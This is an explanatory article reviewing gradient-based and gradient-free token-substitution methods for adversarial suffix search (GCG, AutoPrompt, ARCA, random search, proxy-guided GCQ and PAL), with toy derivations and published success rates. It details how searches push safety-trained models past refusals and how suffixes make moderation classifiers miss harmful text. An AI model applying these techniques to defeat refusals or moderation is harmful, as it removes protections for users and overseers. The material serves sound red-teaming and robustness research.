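# Gradient-based and gradient-free token substitution in adversarial prompt search

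## Background: searching for a prompt one token at a time

Adversarial prompt search is a way of testing safety-trained language models. A program changes a short stretch of a prompt, usually one token at a time, to find wording that makes the model produce output its developers trained it to refuse. The program measures the effect of each change, keeps those that help, and repeats the process. Researchers have published more than thirty versions of this procedure, most of them since 2023, and they disagree about how to choose the changes. Some use the model's gradient, which estimates how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Others choose tokens at random or use a language model to predict which tokens are likely to come next.

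### Refusals, and why evaluators look for ways past them

A language model works on tokens, which are often words or parts of words, from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next token. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. To produce a reply, the software around the model picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

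A language model trained only on internet text will continue almost any prompt. Developers therefore tune it further, usually by training it on tasks phrased as instructions and by using reinforcement learning to favour the outputs human raters prefer (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). One result is that the tuned model refuses harmful requests, replying that it cannot help.

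Refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", and much of the effect of safety training seems to be concentrated in those few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared the next-token probabilities of tuned Llama and Gemma models with those of their untuned versions, and found that they differed most over the first few tokens of the reply and much less afterwards. Even an untuned model gave fewer harmful answers when forced to begin its reply with a refusal phrase. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) still described most safety training as concentrated at the start of the response. Some developers have since moved away from flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training, used for GPT-5, that rewards safe partial answers where earlier models would have refused outright.

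People found the early ways around a model's refusals by hand, mostly by placing a request inside a story or giving a false pretext for it. These examples show that a weakness exists, but they are a poor basis for measuring its size. Evaluators can repeat an automated search across hundreds of requests. They can also use it to look for the worst case, which matters when deciding whether a defence holds.

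A weak search can make a model look safer than it is, though. Carlini and colleagues built test cases in which brute force had already found a successful input, and the best text attacks of the time still missed it. Surviving those attacks was therefore weak evidence that a model was robust. Defenders can also use a good search to train models on the prompts it finds and to detect hidden backdoors, according to Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), whose toolkit *TROPT* puts many of these methods behind one interface.

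### The suffix and the token-forcing loss

In a chat product, the user's message sits inside a template that the user cannot edit. The template includes the developer's instructions before the message and markers showing where the model's turn begins. An attacker controls only the message. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left the request unchanged and followed it with 20 free tokens, called the suffix. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), became the standard point of comparison for later work.

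To tell a better suffix from a worse one, the program needs a number. The searcher chooses a target string, which is an opening for the reply that would count as compliance, and asks how improbable the model finds it. If the target consists of the tokens t₁ to t_T, and x is the suffix, then

L(x) = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | prompt, x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where i runs from 1 to T. Each term is the negative log-probability of one target token, given the prompt, the suffix and the target tokens before it. The sum is zero if the model is certain to begin with the target, and it grows as the target becomes less likely. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents write new attack algorithms, calls this quantity the token-forcing loss.

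As a toy example, suppose a model's vocabulary has six words (*sure*, *sorry*, *pancakes*, *lamp*, *river*, *seven*) and its developers have trained it to refuse requests for pancake recipes. The target is *sure pancakes* and the suffix is *lamp river*. If the model gives *sure* a probability of 0.02, and then gives *pancakes* 0.5, the loss is 3.91 + 0.69 = 4.60 (in natural logarithms). Suppose replacing *river* with *seven* raises the two probabilities to 0.10 and 0.6. The loss falls to 2.81. The model would still refuse most of the time, but compliance is now six times as likely, so a search can keep this swap and try further ones.

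Some papers use a closely related loss. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) minimise the perplexity of the target, which is the exponential of the average loss per target token. For any one target, both measures rank suffixes in the same order.

The evaluator cares about unsafe content, but Carlini and colleagues give a practical reason to target a fixed opening instead. Unsafe content has no single correct wording, so checking for it directly means generating a whole reply, token by token, for every suffix under test. With a known target, one pass through the model scores all the target tokens together. The researchers also found that a model that begins with harmful output tends to continue with it, which the shallow safety training described above would help to explain.

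Zou and colleagues used a target opening that agrees to the request and restates it, which for the toy model would be something like "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes". They had considered targeting only the first word, but a suffix could then succeed by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. The reply would start with "sure" but contain nothing the developers had meant to block. The longer target is still only a proxy, so a low loss does not guarantee an unsafe answer.

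### Attack success rate

The loss guides the search, but papers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which a stated grader judges that the attack produced the unsafe output. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, uses a classifier as the grader. The classifier reads each reply and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the ASR is the average of those labels. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on adversarial testing and found the ASR in 66 of them.

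The choice of grader can change an attack success rate substantially. Wan and colleagues ran GCG on two Llama models and gave the same replies to eight automated graders from the literature. The graders produced rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The gap was much wider in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which used GCG to attack Vicuna-7B. The rate was 90% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 34% when a second language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were.

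The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the number of tries. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate counts requests rather than individual attacks, despite its name. A request usually counts as broken if any one try succeeds. If each try works independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. At p = 0.01, that chance is 1% for one try and about 60% for 90. Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who had reported 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG. The 89% was based on the best of 392 replies per request, while GCG had a single reply. An ASR reported without its grader and number of tries is therefore weak evidence of which search is better.

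### The loop, and how much of the space it covers

Nearly every method in this family runs the same loop:

1. Start from some suffix, often random or filler tokens.
2. Propose candidates, which are changed versions of the current suffix.
3. Measure the loss of each candidate by running the model.
4. Keep the best candidate, or the best few, and return to step 2.

The loop ends when the attack succeeds or the compute budget runs out. Methods differ in how many suffixes they carry forward and what kinds of change they allow, but they differ most in how they generate candidates (step 2). The rule for doing this is called the proposal rule.

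In the toy case the rule hardly matters, because two positions with five alternative words each allow only ten swaps, and a program can try them all. A 20-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000, the size Llama 2 uses, allows about 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single-token swaps. Zou and colleagues tested 512 candidates per step, or one swap in 1,250. Their full run of 500 steps made 256,000 measurements, fewer than half the number of single swaps available from the starting suffix, and the suffixes one swap away change every time the current suffix does. There are nearly 200 billion ways to change two tokens at once, and around 10⁹⁰ complete 20-token suffixes.

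How well a step does by choosing its 512 candidates at random depends on how rare useful swaps are. If one swap in a hundred lowers the loss, 512 random draws will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time, and a cleverer rule can only help by finding larger improvements. If only one in ten thousand does, random draws will find an improvement about 5% of the time, and any rule that concentrates the draws on promising swaps would help a lot. Useful swaps probably become rarer as a search uses up the easy improvements, so the same rule need not be best throughout.

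### Why ordinary gradient descent does not work on text

Attacks on image models can avoid this sampling by using gradient descent, the standard optimization method in machine learning. The method computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats. This works on images because pixel values can change by small amounts. A pixel can go from a brightness of 0.50 to 0.51 and the result is still an image, and thousands of these changes add up.

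Tokens are discrete, so a search program can't change one by a small amount. A token's number in the vocabulary is only a label, so token 4,812 has no useful relation to token 4,813. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the loss changes smoothly as those numbers change. A program can therefore use gradient descent to adjust an embedding and lower the loss. But the resulting embedding will almost always match no token, so it can't be entered as text, and replacing it with that of a nearby token can lose much of the improvement.

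Several methods try to shrink the rounding error. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes one that keeps a soft mixture of tokens at each position, sharpens the mixtures during the run and finally takes the highest-scoring token in each. Similar earlier methods did badly on language models. Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B output an exact string using two of them, GBDA and PEZ, and neither succeeded in any of 100 attempts. GCG, which always works with real tokens, succeeded in 88.

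Carlini and colleagues found that the text attacks available to them mostly failed against aligned chat models. But when they used gradients to adjust the pixels given to models that also accept images, they could easily make those models produce the forbidden output. This suggests that much of the apparent robustness to text attacks came from the difficulty of searching over tokens, and less from safety training.

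### What the searcher can read, and three proposal rules

A searcher with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) observed in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* that a GCG step uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates, and that choosing among them requires only their measured losses. A searcher without the weights can therefore still choose candidates by loss, but needs another way to shortlist them, such as the gradient of a different model whose weights are public.

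Black-box access varies in how much of the model's output the searcher can read. A searcher who can read the logits, or the probabilities of the target tokens, can still compute the token-forcing loss. A searcher who gets only the reply text can see whether the reply began with the target but not how close a failed suffix came, so the search has almost nothing to guide it. The usual workarounds are to have a grader score the replies, or to find a suffix on an open model and hope that it transfers. A method can be gradient-free and still need more than the reply text. For example, a random search that minimises the token-forcing loss needs logits. Ben-Tov and Sharif list the requirements of each search method separately from those of each loss.

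Three groups of researchers use different proposal rules. Zou and colleagues use the gradient to shortlist the swaps that should lower the loss most, then measure the loss for a sample of them. Hayase and colleagues, who consider the gradient a rather weak signal, show that a search can propose random swaps and select among them using only the measured loss. Sadasivan and colleagues draw each token they add to the suffix from a language model's next-token probabilities, which also keeps the text fairly readable.

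A search can combine gradient-based and gradient-free substitution. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) work on a harmless version of the problem, finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. At each step, their program chooses at random between swaps ranked by gradient and swaps drawn from the logits.

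## The case for gradients: ranking swaps by their estimated effect

With unlimited compute, each step of a suffix search would test every possible single-token swap and keep the best one, a procedure known as greedy coordinate descent. A 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 swaps, far too many to test at every step. Zou and colleagues therefore designed GCG to approximate this procedure, using the gradient to estimate which swaps are worth testing.

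The guess takes little computation because all the derivatives it needs can be calculated together. A forward pass runs the model on a text and gives the loss. A backward pass then works back through the same calculation and gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every number that went into it, including the embeddings at all 20 suffix positions. A program can then estimate the effect of all 640,000 swaps using only multiplication and addition. In *AutoPrompt*, the method GCG builds on most directly, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) report that ranking the whole vocabulary at one position takes roughly one forward and one backward pass.

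The estimates can be inaccurate and still help, as long as the shortlist contains a higher proportion of useful swaps than the full set of possible swaps. The search measures a candidate's real loss before adopting it, so a bad estimate wastes only one measurement. Suppose again that one swap in ten thousand lowers the loss, or 64 of the 640,000. Then 512 random draws find at least one of them about 5% of the time. GCG instead draws its 512 from a shortlist of 5,120. If half of the 64 useful swaps are on the shortlist, the draw includes at least one of them 96% of the time. If only a tenth are, it still does so about 47% of the time. With a completely uninformative gradient, the search would do no better than chance and would waste only the backward pass. A misleading gradient could make it do worse than chance by keeping useful swaps off the shortlist.

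### Deriving the estimate

Take one position in the suffix and hold the rest of the prompt fixed. Write the token at that position as a one-hot vector h, which is a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the current token is 1 and all the others are 0. The model turns h into an embedding u by adding up the embeddings of all the tokens, each weighted by its entry in h:

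u = Σᵥ h(v) e(v)

where e(v) is the embedding of token v. When h is one-hot, the sum is just the current token's embedding. But the formula also works for entries between 0 and 1, so the loss L is a smooth function of h, even though only one-hot vectors correspond to real text.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to u, which comes from the backward pass. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to a single entry of h is

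∂L/∂h(v) = e(v) · g

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Swapping token a for token b lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises b's from 0 to 1. If the loss kept changing at its present rate all the way, the total change would be

ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂h(b) − ∂L/∂h(a) = (e(b) − e(a)) · g

This first-order Taylor approximation multiplies the change in embedding by the slope of the loss at the starting point. The backward pass gives a separate gradient g for each of the 20 positions, and multiplying each by the 32,000 token embeddings gives all the predicted changes.

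Some papers omit the current token's term and rank candidates by e(b) · g alone. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) show in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* that this doesn't change the ranking within a position, because the term is the same for every candidate b. The term differs between positions, so a method that looks for the best swap anywhere in a text has to keep it. GCG can omit it because it makes a separate shortlist for each position.

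The weak point in the derivation is the assumption that the slope of the loss stays the same. A token swap jumps from one embedding to another, and the slope may change a lot between them.

### A worked example

Suppose a toy model has four tokens with two-dimensional embeddings (y, z), and *river* is the current token at the position being tested. With the rest of the prompt fixed, let the loss for a token with embedding (y, z) at that position be L = (y − 2)² + 5 − z. (Nobody has such a formula for a real model, so the only way to find the loss for a token is to run the model.) The embedding of *river* is (1, 1), where the loss is 5 and the gradient is (−2, −1).

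The estimated effect of swapping *river* for *seven* is the dot product of the gradient and the change in embedding. The change is (4, 1) − (1, 1) = (3, 0), so the estimate is 3 × (−2) + 0 × (−1) = −6. The same calculation for the other two tokens completes the table.

| Token | Embedding | Predicted change | Measured loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *river* (current) | (1, 1) | – | 5 | – |
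| *seven* | (4, 1) | −6 | 8 | +3 |
| *lamp* | (2, 2) | −3 | 3 | −2 |
| *kettle* | (1, 0) | +1 | 6 | +1 |

With a shortlist of two, the search keeps *seven* and *lamp* and drops *kettle* without running the model on it. It then measures the loss for the remaining two. *Seven* had the best estimate but raises the loss to 8, so the search rejects it and chooses *lamp*, which lowers the loss to 3.

The estimate for *seven* is wrong because the loss stops falling once y reaches 2, and *seven* is well past that point. *Seven* ranks above *lamp* only because its embedding is further away. The dot product is biased toward more distant embeddings, which *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies as a flaw in GCG.

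### From HotFlip to ARCA

Researchers developed this estimate for other problems years before anyone used it against refusals. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it to make a classifier misclassify news stories by changing single characters. The method picks the change with the largest predicted increase in the classifier's loss on the correct label, without measuring the candidates' actual losses to compare them. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, because all the later characters in the word shift by one place.

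HotFlip searches for sequences of edits with a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partly edited texts (ten in the main experiment) and extends each one. It scores a sequence by adding up the estimated effects of its edits, taking a new gradient after every edit. With a beam of width b and r edits, this needs about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring the effect of every possible edit would multiply the forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

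When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed HotFlip to change up to 10% of a story's characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even counting only mistakes the classifier made with at least 0.9 confidence. An attacker that tried random character changes and used only the classifier's output did clearly worse. This early comparison of gradients with chance doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of gradients, because the random attacker searched greedily while the strongest version of HotFlip used beam search.

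Their defence results also favour gradients. Before adversarial training, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time. Training the classifier on examples with random character changes reduced that only to 95.6%, while training on HotFlip's examples reduced it to 69.3%. Defenders still use the method in its original form. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes using it to edit a model's reasoning traces so that they are less useful for training a student model without permission. At each step, the program makes the replacement that it estimates will harm the student model most.

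HotFlip edits one text at a time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, wanted a single short sequence that would mislead a model when attached to any text, so they averaged the gradient over a batch of texts. At each position, their program measured the actual loss on the batch for the 20 to 100 tokens with the best estimates and kept the best one, rather than relying on the top estimate. They found that testing several candidates greatly improved the results. Three added words cut one sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

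They also tried a method closer to ordinary gradient descent, which moves the embedding a small step downhill and then rounds it to the nearest token. Ranking tokens by the linear estimate converged faster, so they used it throughout.

Shin and colleagues adapted this search for a harmless purpose, finding prompts that elicit knowledge already stored in a language model. At each step, AutoPrompt takes one position, shortlists the k tokens with the best estimates, runs the model on each, and keeps the one that makes the right answer most probable. It computes the gradient on one batch of examples and compares the candidates on another, which reduces the chance of keeping a token that suits only the first batch. With these prompts, RoBERTa classified film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, against 85.2% with a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. Zou and colleagues credit AutoPrompt with the idea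 of testing several candidates by their actual loss, but Wallace and colleagues had described the idea a year earlier.

ARCA, a method from Jones and colleagues, updates one position at a time, as AutoPrompt does, but estimates the effect of each swap differently. A gradient at the current token describes the loss only near that token's embedding, and most of the vocabulary is far away. ARCA therefore puts 32 random tokens in the position, computes the gradient at each of them in a single batch, and uses the average gradient to rank the vocabulary. It then measures the loss for the 32 top-ranked candidates and keeps the best one.

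In the toy example, the gradients at *river*, *lamp*, *seven* and *kettle* are (−2, −1), (0, −1), (4, −1) and (−2, −1), which average to (0, −1). The predicted changes are now −1 for *lamp*, 0 for *seven* and +1 for *kettle*. The right token now ranks first, because the slope at *seven* cancels the misleading slope at *river*. ARCA samples its tokens at random from a large vocabulary, so the slopes in a real average will seldom cancel this neatly.

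Jones and colleagues tested ARCA by searching for prompts that would make GPT-2 produce a given output exactly. For three-token phrases from toxic online comments, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%, excluding phrases for which no method ever found a prompt. For the names of US senators, the rates were 72% and 58%. The difference comes from ARCA's averaging of gradients, since both methods measured 32 candidates per step and were otherwise the same on these tasks. ARCA computed 32 gradients for each one of AutoPrompt's, so its steps took more computation, but Jones and colleagues report that it was still much faster overall.

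ARCA has a second component, for searches that edit the model's output as well as the prompt. The gradient can't help choose the last output token, because that token's embedding affects only what comes after it, so the derivative there is zero. But a single forward pass gives the exact probability of every token at that position, and ARCA adds this to the estimate. So by early 2023 a gradient method was already using a language model's own next-token probabilities. In a search for French text that GPT-2 would continue in English, ARCA found some examples and AutoPrompt found none.

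### Greedy Coordinate Gradient, step by step

GCG goes back to a single gradient at the current suffix, as in AutoPrompt, but spreads its candidates over all the positions. With the usual settings, a run goes as follows:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once on the request, the current suffix and the target. This gives the gradient at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates. The 20 shortlists contain 5,120 swaps in all.
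3. Draw 512 candidates. For each one, choose a position at random and then a token at random from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate and record its token-forcing loss.
5. Replace the suffix with the candidate that has the lowest loss, and return to step 1. Stop after 500 steps.

The gradient is used only to cut the 32,000 tokens at each position to a shortlist of 256. Every token on the shortlist then has the same chance of being tested, about one in ten at each step, regardless of its rank. That may be sensible, since Cardoso and colleagues found little relation between a token's rank on the shortlist and its chance of improving the loss.

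An approximate gradient may be enough if it only has to point the search in roughly the right direction. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) skip the backward pass and use linear regression to predict the gradient from the model's internal state during the forward pass. In tests that changed embeddings directly, this produced over six times as many successful attacks per second, although each attempt was less likely to succeed.

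Step 5 compares the candidates with one another but not with the current suffix. If all 512 are worse, the search still moves to the best of them and the loss goes up. This can help the search escape a local minimum, but the last suffix of a run may not be the best one found. When Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes to use on other models, they took the one with the lowest loss from the whole run.

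Choosing positions at random also leaves some gradient information unused. A positive derivative for the current token, e(a) · g, suggests that reducing that token's weight would lower the loss. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* that GCG's winning swaps usually replaced tokens with positive derivatives, and they built a faster variant that changes only those tokens.

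GCG can also search for one suffix that works on many requests, as Wallace and colleagues had done for classifiers. It limits each request's gradient to unit length so that no single request dominates, adds up the gradients, and chooses the candidate with the lowest total loss. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

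The same addition works across models that share a vocabulary. The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector has one entry per token in the vocabulary, so gradients from a small model and a large one can be added entry by entry, even if their embedding gradients have different lengths.

### GCG against AutoPrompt in 2023

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt on two open chat models. Both methods ran for 500 steps with 20 free tokens, shortlists of 256 tokens, and 512 candidates per step. In one test, the model had to produce a given harmful string exactly. In the other two, it had to make a reasonable attempt at carrying out a harmful request, first with a separate suffix for each request and then with one suffix fitted to 25 requests. The table gives the 2023 success rates.

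| Test | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Vicuna-7B | 25% | 88% |
| Exact string | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3% | 57% |
| One suffix per request | Vicuna-7B | 95% | 99% |
| One suffix per request | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45% | 56% |
| Shared suffix, 100 new requests | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
| Shared suffix, 100 new requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 84% |

The exact-string results are the most informative. Scoring them requires no judgement about what counts as harmful, and they can show a difference between the methods more clearly than requests to Vicuna, where both nearly always succeed. GCG's advantage on them is very large for what Zou and colleagues call a "seemingly minor change". A plausible reason is that AutoPrompt chooses a position before testing whether any swap there will help. If the position already holds a good token, the whole step is wasted. GCG tests around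 26 swaps at each position and can take the best improvement from any of them.

Some of the gap may come from the settings. A single position with a shortlist of 256 allows at most 256 different swaps, so if the researchers applied the shared settings literally, at least half of AutoPrompt's 512 measurements were repeats. A longer shortlist would have made the comparison fairer. Ben-Tov and Sharif cite GCG as a case where subtle changes to an existing algorithm had large effects, which is one of their reasons for comparing optimizers under matched compute.

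On Llama-2, GCG's success rate was 56% with individual suffixes and 84% with a shared suffix on requests that weren't used to find it. This is surprising because a suffix that only has to work on one request should be easier to find. The shared search uses more compute per step because it tests each candidate on several requests, and adding up gradients may cancel some of their noise. But AutoPrompt had the same advantages and did worse with a shared suffix than with individual ones.

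GCG works on harmless targets too. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024; James Zou, not Andy Zou, the GCG paper's first author) ran it for 1,000 steps per target to make models output ordinary sentences word for word. On Vicuna-7B it succeeded for 66% of opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, 40% of news headlines and 35% of sentences from corporate emails. The rate for harmful strings was 81%, and the four sets ranked in the same order on the smaller Llama 2 model. Safety training had evidently not made the harmful strings harder to elicit, although the sets also differed in how predictable their texts were.

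Targets of up to ten tokens succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on the smaller Llama 2 model, while targets of more than 22 tokens succeeded less than 20% and 10% of the time, respectively. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the suffix mainly influences the first few tokens of the reply, since each later token also depends on the ones before it. Lengthening the suffix from 20 to 30 free tokens raised the Llama 2 success rate on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%.

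The estimate had existed since 2017 but did not work on chat models until 2023. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because earlier researchers mostly attacked classifiers, where an attack counted only if the changed text kept its meaning. That requirement rules out most swaps. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words and required near-synonyms, they fooled a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had labelled correctly. A suffix has no meaning to preserve, so the search can use any token in the vocabulary.

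The 2023 comparison is strong evidence for spreading candidates over all positions, but it does not test the gradient itself, because the other two methods in it, GBDA and PEZ, also use gradients. It did not include a version of GCG with the 512 candidates drawn from the whole vocabulary, which would have shown how much the shortlist contributes.

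## The case for random swaps: keeping the search and dropping the gradient

In 2024, two groups ran the comparison missing from the GCG paper by drawing candidate tokens at random from the whole vocabulary. In both experiments, random search beat GCG as Zou and colleagues had published it, but both groups had also improved other parts of the method.

GCG uses the gradient only to filter candidate swaps, so Hayase and colleagues reasoned that anyone who can measure the loss could use a different filter or none. They took GCG's reliance on measured losses as a sign that the gradient is weak. If the gradient reliably identified the best swap, GCG would not need to measure hundreds of candidates at every step.

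This argument is inconclusive because even an inaccurate gradient can produce a useful shortlist. Measuring how much the filter helps requires experiments.

### Filtering with a different model

Hayase and colleagues call their main method Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ). At each step, GCQ takes the best suffix from a buffer of earlier finds and tries thousands of random single-token swaps. It measures the loss of each on a proxy, a model the searcher can run locally, and sends only the best few to the target model. In one experiment, it tested 8,192 swaps on the proxy for every 32 it sent to the target. GCQ uses no gradients, even from the proxy.

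With Vicuna-13B as the proxy, GCQ made Vicuna-7B output 38.8% of a set of harmful strings word for word. Suffixes that GCG optimised on the 13B model alone produced none of the strings on the 7B model. A related model can therefore be useful for finding candidate swaps even when suffixes optimised only on that model fail on the target.

The starting prompt also mattered a lot. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, GCQ elicited 86.0% of the 574 strings for at most 20 cents each. But the researchers had chosen starting prompts likely to draw out the target, and 28% of the strings appeared before the search had changed anything. When they tried random starting prompts on 20 of the strings, they elicited only two.

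The Proxy-Guided Attack on LLMs (*PAL*; Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) takes gradients from the proxy as well. It uses them to shortlist 256 tokens per position, then draws 128 candidates, much as GCG does. It keeps the 32 candidates with the lowest loss on the proxy and measures only those on the target. The attacker can also fine-tune the proxy on the target's replies during the run to make the two models more alike.

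The Random-Search Attack on LLMs (RAL) is PAL without the proxy. It draws 32 candidates uniformly at random, tests them on the target model and moves to the best. Sitawarin and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-2-7B with 50 harmful requests and a limit of 25,000 queries per request. Human labellers judged that RAL had produced harmful content for 26% of the requests and PAL for 48%. (Fine-tuning the proxy lowered PAL's rate to 42% on this model, though it helped on GPT-3.5 Turbo.) Under a stricter measure, requiring the model to output the target opening word for word, the rates were 10% for RAL and 38% for PAL.

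Comparing RAL with PAL doesn't isolate the gradient's value, because PAL also starts from a suffix already optimised on the proxy and uses the proxy's measured losses to discard three-quarters of its candidates. Either difference could account for much of PAL's advantage.

RAL's 26% success rate also doesn't show how far random search can go. Sitawarin and colleagues designed both methods for commercial interfaces, where measuring a full loss can take many queries because each query covers only one token of the target. To save queries, the search drops a candidate as soon as the model fails to produce the next target token. Even so, 25,000 queries test fewer than 25,000 candidates, while a full GCG run measures 256,000. The results are from 2024 and the model is from 2023, but RAL was one of the first black-box searches to have any real success against Llama-2-7B.

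### Searching with no filter at all

Sitawarin and colleagues also ran a more direct test, with full access to the model. They built GCG++, an improved GCG that uses a different loss, adjusts the target string to the model's usual formatting and never tests the same suffix twice. After 1,000 steps, GCG++ made Llama-2-7B output the exact target opening for 94% of the 50 requests. A version with random candidates did so for 78%, and the original GCG for 56%.

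The random version's lead over the original GCG is weak evidence about gradients, because most of it came from the target string. Adjusting the format alone raised GCG from 56% to 76%. Comparing the two versions of GCG++ is more useful, though it slightly favours the gradient because the random version used the ordinary token-forcing loss. With that loss and the other improvements, the gradient version reached 88%, so the gradient helped the attack succeed on about five more requests in 50. Sitawarin and colleagues concluded that gradients are "only moderately useful for GCG-style attacks".

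Hayase and colleagues reached a similar result with a different search, which needs neither a proxy nor a gradient. While GCG spreads its candidates over all the positions, the proxy-free variant of GCQ concentrates on one:

1. Try one random replacement at each position and measure the loss of each resulting suffix.
2. Find the position where the replacement lowered the loss most.
3. Spend the rest of the step's trials on random tokens at that position, and keep the best.

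Suppose the suffix is *lamp river kettle* and its loss is 4.6. One random replacement at each position gives losses of 4.5, 3.9 and 4.8. The program then uses its remaining trials on the middle position, where the replacement gave the lowest loss.

One random word can show where to search because the measurement reflects both removing the old token and adding the new one. If the suffix improves when *river* is replaced, many other words in its place would probably improve it too. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that GCG's winning swaps usually replace tokens whose derivatives suggest they are making the suffix worse. AutoPrompt also works on one position per step, but chooses it before testing any replacements there.

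Hayase and colleagues compared this search with GCG on eliciting harmful strings from Vicuna-7B, plotting the success rate against the number of loss queries. The search needed about half as many queries as GCG to reach the same success rate when it used gradients to choose tokens, and it still outperformed GCG by about 30% when it chose them at random.

The twofold saving therefore comes from the new way of choosing positions. The effect of dropping the gradient is the difference between the new search with gradients and without them. If the 30% refers to queries saved, then for a success rate that GCG reaches in 100 queries, the new search needs 50 with gradients and 70 without, which is about 40% more.

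The researchers also used the proxy-free search to find suffixes that stop content moderation classifiers from flagging harmful text. Without a suffix, OpenAI's moderation model failed to flag about 34% of the 574 strings. A single 20-token suffix, fitted to 20 of the strings, raised that to 99.2% on the other 554. Finding it took 2,000 requests, each scoring 32 texts. Against Llama Guard 7B, an open moderation model, separate 20-token suffixes succeeded for 87% of the strings after 320 queries. Classifiers are probably easier targets than chat models because the search only has to lower a score, not make the model output an exact sequence of words.

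In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, a more recent study, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) found almost no difference between random and gradient-based candidates. Each step of their method, RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), makes 1,024 random swaps in the current suffix, measures them all and moves to the best. They compared a stripped-down version with GCG on Llama-2-7B, giving both methods 20-token suffixes, 250,000 loss evaluations and a single final attempt. The random search succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points) and GCG on 45% (±5).

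### Simpler searches and their very high success rates

Other random searches have reported success rates near 100%, but the search is only partly responsible for them.

The simplest random-swap method comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. Their program starts with a 25-token suffix and tests one change at a time. It replaces a short block of neighbouring tokens at a random position and keeps the change only if it makes the first target token more likely. A run tests at most 10,000 candidates, about 4% of the number in a full GCG run. It also needs less memory than GCG because it stores nothing for a backward pass.

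Andriushchenko and colleagues placed each request inside a handwritten prompt before searching for a suffix. They also used self-transfer, their term for starting the search from a suffix that has already worked on an easier request. The table gives success rates on 50 requests, counting a reply as a success only if GPT-4 scored it 10 out of 10.

| Model | Handwritten prompt alone | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
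|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |

The search clearly matters here, since the handwritten prompt alone achieved little on these models. But the prompt probably made the search much easier, so the results can't be compared with GCG's success rates on bare requests. The method also depends on which handwritten prompt it starts from. On R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG suffixes, the standard prompt alone succeeded on 8% of requests, and random search with self-transfer raised that to only 12%. A different handwritten prompt succeeded on 90% before any search.

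Random search also works less well when measurements are noisy. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times and got varying log-probabilities, even with settings meant to make the output repeatable. Because of this noise, a program that accepts every apparent improvement will sometimes keep a useless change. They found that the search was less effective but still worked.

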